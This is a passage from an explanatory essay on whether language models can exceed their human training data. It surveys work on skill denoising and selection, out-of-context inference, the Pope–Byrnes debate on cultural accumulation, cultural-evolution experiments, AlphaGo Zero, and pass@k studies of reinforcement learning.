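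A rating of 1500 is far below master level, so these models did nothing that people can't do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Combining what different people know

People often share errors, and a majority vote preserves them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways a model might outperform its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts, who each knew part of a large network of invented facts and wrote short paragraphs about what they believed.

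The first way, which they call *skill denoising*, is the one from the chess experiment. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made their errors at random, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common.

*Skill selection* can work when most people are wrong in the same way, provided that the people who know a subject write about it more. For example, suppose that 95 people share a misconception about contract law and write one sentence each about it, while five lawyers write 40 sentences each. The training text then contains 200 correct sentences and 95 wrong ones. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

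E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a is the one writing about it. In other words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions they answer better. In the simulation, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each one knew only a small part of the network. On the real internet, the condition probably holds for contract law and may fail for subjects on which everyone has an opinion.

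*Skill generalization* means answering a question that no single expert could. Suppose one expert knows that Ana's employer is Ben, and another knows that Ben was born in Lima. Neither can say where Ana's employer was born, but a model trained on both experts' writing might be able to. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on single facts and 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. On questions that needed two experts, it scored 34 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37 per cent.

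When the model could write down the intermediate step, its score rose to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into skill selection, because each step is now something a single expert knows. The low score without writing shows that a model can hold a lot of knowledge it can't connect, and the researchers' early tests suggested that larger models would do only slightly better. Their framework doesn't cover a fourth possibility, *skill discovery*.

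### Stating what no document says

Even for a two-step question, someone has written down each part of the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact when the training text contains only scattered evidence for it. They replaced "Paris" with "City 50337" and gave GPT-3.5 further training on statements of the city's distance and direction from other cities. One statement might put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance places the city on a circle, a second leaves at most two points, and a third usually determines which is correct. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

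They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples for each city. When they asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right one 56 per cent of the time. When they asked it to choose between the city's typical food and that of neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent. The training examples included no such questions, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning first.

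Models in other experiments saw only the inputs and outputs of simple functions. After training on many pairs from one function, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6, the model could often write the function's definition, which was to divide by three and round down. Other models saw single coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many examples. The models' answers were often inaccurate, but the researchers could use the probabilities they gave to tell which of the two biases 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on.

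The ability was unreliable, especially for more complicated functions, and combining two learned functions worked only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, though differences other than size may explain this.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's input instead of training it on them. The model essentially failed the city task, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. This fits Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights, although the model was not allowed to reason in writing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that when a model picks up structure from its input, it largely cannot use that structure for other tasks. But most of the reasoning models in that study, which write at length before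 answering, did reasonably well.

Later experiments have found other inferences of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two findings by Betley and colleagues. Models trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code they wrote was insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses studies in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when they were also trained on examples that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the others. If pretraining has the same effect, it could help models with skill selection by making them depend less on how often experts write.

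All these experiments used purpose-built datasets, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that hidden facts may be harder to infer from ordinary text, where most documents are irrelevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on ordinary text from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of grammar, such as preferring "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each point, they estimated how strongly every training sentence affected the models' preferences, then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences among those that did not use the construction directly.

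Models retrained without those sentences did worse on all 15 points than models retrained without the same number of similar, randomly chosen sentences. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The removed sentences were much more likely than the random ones to share part of the construction's structure. The models therefore learned rules partly from sentences that didn't contain them. However, the largest losses were generally on points the models had never learned well.

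Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such training changes inside a model. On several of these tasks, the training mostly taught the model to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. In a model trained to prefer safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". Training a steering vector directly, without changing any weights, also produced the inferences.

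Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, and that training only teaches the model to point to it. They call this hypothesis fuzzy, and it doesn't explain why the vector learned for a code-named city was very different from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the city's real name and for its code name. But it would explain how a model that knows a lot about Paris can recognise it from distances alone. If the hypothesis is right, the same training would probably work much less well for something the model had no concept of.

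### How new the results are

Denoising and skill selection usually produce answers that some people already give. They can make a model more accurate than any of its sources, but most of what it writes is new only in its wording. Sometimes the most common of many unreliable answers is a fact nobody was sure of, and identifying it is a modest new result, like the price that emerges from a market.

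A model can clearly reach new results by generalizing skills and by drawing inferences from scattered evidence. A million separate facts make about 500 billion pairs, and nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of them for interesting consequences. Thousands of patients' messages might together reveal a drug's side effect, even if none of them mentions the drug as the cause. In the experiments, though, the researchers already knew the hidden facts, and the models could state them using familiar concepts such as cities, coins and division.

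None of these experiments shows a model forming a new concept that it could use to state further results. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, since pretraining rewards any internal concept that makes the text easier to predict, whether or not a writer had it in mind. Training on tables of planetary positions, for example, would reward a network for finding something like the law of gravity. But the concept has to help predict text that already exists. Cayley's algebra of matrices would have helped very little in predicting mathematics written before 1850, because it was useful mostly for work that nobody had done yet. Zahavy's argument implies that general relativity would also have helped little in predicting the text written before it.

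Open-ended accumulation would also require the text to keep growing. A model's inferences from a fixed collection of documents can lead to further inferences in later training only if a person or program writes them down and trains a model on them.

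## The view that culture made humans inventive and that models already share in it

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks humans pulled far ahead of other animals because they found a way to keep what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better. Language models learn from the record people kept, so on this view they already have the advantage culture gave humans. The argument depends on what drove human progress, which anthropologists and psychologists were disputing before language models existed.

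### Learning that died with the learner

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its young inherit its genes but start learning again from the beginning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this was also true of our ancestors until culture let each generation pass on part of its knowledge.

Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two small changes a second, then in a generation of 20 years it makes about

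2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

changes, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture would accumulate information more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These figures are guesses, since nobody knows how much information a change in a brain or a gene pool carries. But they would have to be badly wrong to alter the conclusion. If only one part in 100 million survived, culture would still be over 12 times as fast.

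The gain was sudden because people had already been doing all that learning and losing the results. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model on text that already contains much of what people have saved, rather than training billions of short-lived models, deleting them all, and then slightly adjusting the design. Some researchers have built systems with two levels, in which an outer process shapes an inner learner, as evolution shaped the brain. Pope cites one such method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner learning as on the outer process, and later work that did about as well with almost no inner learning.

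Developers also discard earlier work when they train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the work from all the earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the computing power used to train the newest one.

Pope allows that AI could progress rapidly by doing AI research or by collecting its own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people can. But he expects either to produce a smaller leap than culture gave humans. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critic objects that humans did the same things. The critic compares an AI system that improves the training of other systems to a person working out how to teach, and one that seeks out data to a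 parent preparing lessons for a child. Pope replies in the comments on the *Response* that the scale differs. He thinks culture suddenly let about a billion times as much learning contribute to human progress, and he sees nothing in AI development that could produce a change of that size.

Another critic doubts Pope's biology, arguing that animals also have ways around the loss of knowledge at death, since they pass on hormones, microbes, learned behaviour and structures such as beaver dams, yet only humans became so inventive. One answer is that these channels have reached their limit and give every generation the same head start, whereas the amount that people pass on keeps growing. This fits Morgan and Feldman's distinction between animal cultures that eventually stop accumulating and a human culture that hasn't. But something besides transmission must then explain why people could pass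 on more and more.

### What Byrnes thinks is missing

Byrnes replies that Pope's argument explains how ideas spread but not how people select good ones or keep building on them. He points out that people went from making stone tools 100,000 years ago to making nuclear weapons today with much the same brains. Nobody outside the species gave them better data or a better design along the way. Language models also improve from year to year, but people supply the extra layers, the new data and the new training methods.

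Byrnes had made a related point in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Suppose someone has a week to think of a good AI experiment. In one version, a random number generator chooses what she reads from all the papers and textbooks in the field, and she must spend exactly one second on each word. In the other, she can follow whatever seems promising, reread confusing passages, and stop to think. Byrnes found it obvious that she would get much further in the second version, and he compared the first to the way language models train. He thought that if someone found a way for models to study in the second way, progress could be very fast, as it was for AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess in days.

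Another commenter agreed that the second reader would do better but saw no reason to expect a sudden jump. At the time, models learned more efficiently by predicting text than by anything like independent study, and the commenter expected such study to improve gradually, as other methods do. In the same thread, Pope suggested that when a model learns from scoring its own answers, its judgement might improve along with the answers. So he had already allowed for some of the improvement in judgement that Byrnes later said Pope had overlooked.

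A third commenter suggested that models might still get a second boost from culture, because written knowledge is much more useful to a reader who can understand it. The commenter imagined copying their own mind at the age of 12 and leaving the copies to study the internet for 1,000 years, and expected them to achieve little. The commenter thought copies made at 19 would probably fail too, but might achieve a great deal if they were mature enough to plan their studies and divide the work. This is speculation, but Pope's argument doesn't account for the possibility that models have received the whole written record without yet being able to use most of it. If so, a modest improvement in understanding could produce a large gain.

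### Explorers who died where others lived well

Anthropologists and psychologists have a similar disagreement about the human past. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people live in so many habitats because they learn from one another. They think no one person is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Steven Pinker puts more weight on reasoning. He argues that our ancestors survived by working out what causes what, and that this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, each making the others more useful.

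Henrich supports the cultural view with cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and none of his 129 men survived. Inuit had lived in the region for generations by hunting seals through holes in the ice, sewing warm clothes from caribou skins and building snow houses. Roald Amundsen learned from the Inuit when he spent two winters on the same island from 1903, and he survived.

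Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in a way that made it safe. The explorers ate it without preparing it properly and grew weaker. Both died, but their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him.

The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the people around them, and they had every reason to think hard. These cases are therefore good evidence that intelligence can't quickly replace inherited knowledge, but they don't show where that knowledge came from, because the explorers had a few months or years to solve problems that local people had worked on for generations. The inventor of the snow house may have reasoned it out. Franklin's party would also have been hard to feed from the land because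 it was so large, and illness may have weakened the men.

In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace asked why natural selection would give foragers a brain capable of higher mathematics. Pinker answers that people think about abstract subjects by analogy, using abilities that evolved for reasoning about objects, places and one another, and that they combine simple ideas into complicated ones. This might explain how Cayley could think about matrices with a brain that had evolved for foraging, but not why people with such brains lived for tens of thousands of years without any algebra, which the cultural view explains better.

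### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Participants could move a weight on each of its four spokes to any of 12 positions. Weights close to the centre make the wheel easier to spin, while weights placed so that its centre of mass starts high and towards the slope give it a better start. The fastest wheel needs some of both.

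The researchers arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth (the maximum possible was about 154). This cut the time a wheel took to roll down from about 29 seconds to about 25. The students' understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.60 correct predictions out of ten, and the fifth averaged 4.47.

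In another 14 chains, students could write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Speeds rose at a similar rate, and understanding still barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Fifteen received a theory about how close the weights should be to the centre, and 17 received one about the centre of mass. Students in these two groups understood the factor in their theory better than students without a theory did, but understood the other factor worse. The theory narrowed what they tried, so they seldom saw evidence of the other factor's effect.

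Derex and his colleagues concluded that people can develop good technology by keeping small improvements, without reasoning any better. *Cultural evolution* (2021) describes similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Research on bow-making among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, suggests that people can develop sophisticated technology without fully understanding why it works. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* adds that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough.

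However, the track reduced how much the students had to work out for themselves. It timed every wheel, which gave them a quick, easy outside check that was almost impossible to misinterpret. A student who understood nothing could still see that 25 seconds was better than 29. The researchers had also invented the wheel, divided it into four adjustable parts and decided what counted as success.

The students also used intuition in their search. They tended to put the centre of mass in the best quarter of the wheel, and the researchers accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement. A better test of reasoning would compare people who can use such intuitions with people who can't.

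### How much reasoning adds

Some researchers used the same task to argue for the role of reasoning. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), participants received incomplete or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels again improved along the chains, but this time participants' understanding improved too, and the designs gradually became more alike. The researchers concluded that people had used their understanding of the mechanics to reconstruct the missing information, so faithful transmission depended partly on reasoning. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* also describes the wheel task as one that both sides have used.

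Reasoning plays a clearer role in basket-making. The experiment in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* included people who had never made a basket and learned alone, and they made baskets and improved them. Someone who finds a discarded tool may also be able to work out how it was made. This is much less likely when the reasons for each step are hard to see, as in preparing cassava, a root that can poison people if this is done badly.

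Both wheel studies measured only whether understanding rose along with speed, so neither could show how much reasoning contributed. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tried to measure that contribution directly in two online experiments with 900 participants. One group adjusted a simulated wheel. A second group moved four sliders, without knowing that they stood for weights, and earned exactly what the corresponding wheel would have earned. A third group moved the same sliders, but the researchers had randomly shuffled the payoffs among the 20,736 possible settings, so there was no pattern to understand.

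Payments rose along the chains in every group:

| Group | Rise per generation, first experiment (pence) | Rise per generation, second experiment (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The third group shows that copying and luck can produce improvement without reasoning. A chain that always keeps its best attempt will improve even if everyone in it is guessing. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 40 pence, the best of n random attempts is worth 40n/(n + 1) pence on average, which is 20 for one attempt, about 33 for five, and over 38 for 25.

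Reasoning still helped. In the first experiment, people with unshuffled sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt than people with shuffled ones, although much of this gain was probably accidental. People liked to start with evenly balanced settings, which always made the wheel roll and earned 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.44 for unbalanced settings. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels instead of fast ones. The benefit of having a pattern to learn fell to about 4 pence and came mostly in the first three generations.

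Participants who knew that the task involved a wheel did not do measurably better than those who saw plain sliders. Saral and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of what works helps most when designs are bad, and helps less when they are already good and most changes make them worse. In the second experiment, though, the best designs were close to ones that didn't roll at all, which would have slowed progress in any case.

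Blind search works here because there are only 20,736 settings. A bow with 20 features, each with 12 options, would have nearly four billion trillion versions. If similar bows shoot about equally well, people could still find a good one by making small changes. But a change that helps only when combined with several others would be very hard to find by luck. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their task covers only improving an existing device. Inventing a new one, or finding a new use for an old one, may require more reasoning.

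### Children who made a language

The same disagreement appeared in the comments on another of Byrnes's posts, in which he predicts that a new kind of AI will suddenly overtake language models. He argued that neuroscientists can't yet have a complete theory of how the human cortex learns, because if they did, a simulation based on it could do whatever people can do, including inventing new sciences. A critic answered that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do very little without 5 to 15 years of upbringing. The critic knew of several brilliant people with little formal schooling, but of none who had grown up without other people to imitate.

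Byrnes accepted part of this and changed his wording to say only that a complete theory *could* be turned into such a simulation. But he denied that the upbringing would be hard to provide, arguing that clever and energetic people teach themselves if they have a library or the internet. He guessed that a simulated world with blocks to stack and free access to the internet would probably be enough. This concedes a good deal to the critic, because a learner who depends on the internet has access to much of what earlier generations worked out.

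The critic also said that nobody invented language the way a computer scientist invents an algorithm. Language probably arose over centuries or millennia, the critic argued, so nobody should expect a program to create a language without similar time and a reason to communicate. Byrnes replied with the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and used improvised gestures with their hearing families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. Their teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children signed to one another in the playground and on the bus. Within a few years they had the beginnings of a new language, and younger children developed its grammar further. The psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues reported in 2004 that the first pupils usually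 used a single movement to show something rolling downhill, as hearing people do when they gesture. Later pupils more often used one sign for rolling and another for the direction, which let them combine each with other signs.

This is strong evidence that a language needn't take millennia to develop, and that children can add structure nobody taught them. But it doesn't show that an isolated mind can invent a language. The children had not developed one while they lived apart, and the grammar grew as new pupils learned from older ones and changed what they learned. They also had gestures to start from, and their brains may already have been adapted to language, unlike those of the first people to speak.

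Byrnes contrasted the children with a language model trained on no grammatical text, which he said would never produce grammar. Another commenter mentioned 2017 work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents trained together developed signals that people could interpret. The agents' language was very limited, but the result suggests that a group of programs that need to communicate is a fairer comparison with the children.

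### What the human record predicts for models

If the cultural view is right, models trained on the written record should already have much of what made people inventive. Further gains should come from a larger stock of knowledge, more exchange between models and better ways to keep what works. Groups of models should be able to improve a design they only partly understand, as the students did with the wheel. Henrich's population model also suggests that many varied models would achieve more than many identical copies.

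If human inventiveness came mostly from individual reasoning, reading what people produced might not enable a model to produce more of it. The model would then do well with familiar methods but struggle when it had to change them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about people. Someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may be helpless if the usual materials run out. But people have also written down why their methods work. A model that learns from a chemistry textbook may learn the explanation it needs to adapt a procedure, even if it could never have found that explanation itself.

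Both views can be partly true. Early stone tools improved slowly, which suggests that copying alone may not be enough for invention. People with modern brains went a long time without algebra, which shows that a modern brain alone isn't enough either. How much reasoning people need also depends on the problem. They can find the faster wheel with a stopwatch, but they need discernment to recognize a promising concept, as Cayley did with matrices.

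Pope and Byrnes also have different causes of a leap in mind. Pope may be right that models can't repeat the sudden gain humans got when they began to keep what they learned. That wouldn't rule out the leap Byrnes expects, which would come from a system that can judge its own ideas and keep learning from them.

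## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that pretraining lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the most obvious way for a model to move beyond its human training data, because it rewards any answer that passes a check. But the model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it, and at first it produces what it learned in pretraining. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, the human data still limits what the model can do.

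### Go and chess without human games

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind showed that a program could surpass human Go players without learning from human games. Its earlier program AlphaGo Lee, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning to predict experts' moves. The 2017 program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

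For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. A search guided by these numbers then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program chooses its moves from π until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that discourages overfitting, training then reduces

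(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum is over the possible moves. The first part makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second has the same form as the loss in pretraining, but the network learns to predict the moves its own search preferred, where a language model learns to predict what a person wrote. Since the search plays better than the network alone, the network always has a stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

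The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later played previously unknown variations more often. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

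AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. During training, it found all twelve of the most popular human openings.

The rules of Go gave the program the legal moves, the board position after each move, and the winner at the end, so its search could look ahead without ever being wrong about the board. Self-play also kept the difficulty right, because one side won every game, so even random play gave the network something to learn from. By contrast, a program that checks answers to mathematics problems supplies only the final verdict, and a beginner may fail a very hard problem every time.

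Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point to another difference in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A Go player has at most 362 options on each turn, while a language model chooses each token from perhaps 100,000, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which already writes sensible attempts. Attempts that depart far from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning may keep the model close to where it began.

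### Counting attempts

Researchers try to tell new abilities from more frequent old ones by giving each model many attempts at every problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's score on a test is the average of this over the problems.

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 70 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 30.

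| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 8 | 15% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

In this example, training raised the score at one attempt by 61 points, so the trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. But the training added no ability, because the trained model can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't. It also can no longer solve 30 problems that the base model sometimes got right.

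### Crossings in real models

Yue and colleagues compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

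They also followed one model with 7 billion weights through training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
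| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps, when the model's score at 256 attempts fell very little. Over the next 300 steps, the model improved by 16 points on the problems it was training on but by only 3 points on problems outside the training set, and the range of problems it could solve narrowed faster. Training doesn't always narrow this range, though. With a different training algorithm, the model scored 69.7 per cent at 256 attempts on problems outside the training set, slightly above the base model.

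The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models missed. With many attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the small model learned may have come from that training.

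### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. In a set of school word problems, 24 of the 25 problems they checked had at least one sound solution. On the 2024 AIME, five out of six did, not counting one unclear case.

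However, one of the base model's solutions printed as correct uses a sound method but reaches the right answer by luck, because two arithmetic errors cancel. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 instead of 905, subtracts, and reaches the correct answer of 73.

This objection applies less to programming, because a wrong program seldom passes every test. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model overtook the trained one there too when both had many attempts. But Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that their AceReason-Nemotron model stayed ahead of its starting model on recent programming problems with up to 1,024 attempts.

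In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt, and the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. They compared a 32-billion-weight base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up when they scored only the answers, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when they scored the reasoning too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

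The 2025 result is the more convincing of the two, because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. A base model's training data may include older problems with their solutions, and more attempts give the model more chances to reproduce them. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore make a base model look more capable at high k than it is. Wen and colleagues found little difference between the models on two easier tests, perhaps because of contamination or because the problems were easy. They found no improvement on Minerva. Their results also come from one pair of models and depend on an automatic judge, which makes mistakes and may favour reasoning written in a style like its own.

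Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. If a share c of the attempts have sound reasoning, these score

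(1 − c)(α − β)/σ

on average, and the flawed attempts score −c(α − β)/σ. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the averages are about +1.5 and −0.4. As long as α is greater than β, the training makes sound reasoning more frequent.

The proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers. If c is zero, there is no sound attempt to reinforce. The proof therefore shows how training can make occasional sound reasoning more frequent, which Yue and colleagues could accept, but not how it could produce reasoning that the model never used before training.

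### Possible in principle and reachable in practice

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle a base model could write any text. Likewise, AlphaGo Zero's network could in principle play any sequence of legal moves before training. If it chose evenly among 200 legal moves each turn, it would play a particular sequence of 100 moves with a probability of about 1 in 10²³⁰. Nobody would say that the untrained network could already play Go like a champion, because an ability that appears only after an astronomical number of attempts is not one the model has in any useful sense.

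Yue and colleagues recognize this, so they limit the number of attempts to what is practical. But a success rate of 2 per cent is still not much of an ability unless something can pick out the right answer. A test suite can do that for a program, but in fields without a checker, a person given 50 answers from the base model has no easy way to tell which one is right.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.02 will finish the task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, while one that succeeds with probability 0.9 will finish it 35 per cent of the time. Training that only makes good single steps more frequent can therefore make a long task feasible, if the model can put the steps together. Tests made of short problems may not show this at all.

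### Longer training

The run that Yue and colleagues followed lasted only 450 steps. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had trained on one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning after long training but also acknowledged some loss in performance when the models had many attempts.

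Other results are less encouraging. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they started from. A model scores nothing if it runs out of tokens before answering, so it can improve its score just by learning to finish in time. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change in scores. On the problems where this mattered most at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68 per cent and the starting models 44 per cent, but the starting models scored 80 per cent when given 64,000 tokens.

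When the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from more reliable answers to problems they could already solve sometimes. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. This test can count too many problems as beyond the model, since a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 85 per cent of the time. Even so, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

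ProRL v2, one of the 20 models, improved in physics at the token limit it had trained with because it finished its answers in time. The four models most affected by their token limits, including ProRL v2, also became somewhat more reliable by a second measure, which considers only problems that both the starting and trained models finish. Yang's tests covered only physics and mathematics, so long training may still have expanded what ProRL v2 can do elsewhere. The figures for newly solved problems also subtract problems that only the starting model solved, so equal losses could hide real gains. All 20 starting models already wrote out long reasoning before answering, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

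*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a training run that seemed to have stopped improving. When the researchers continued it for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so stopping early can hide a gain. They also examined 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average chance of solving each on a single random attempt was already 23.5 per cent. These problems were therefore well within its range and are weak evidence of whether training can extend that range.

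### Combining skills the model already has

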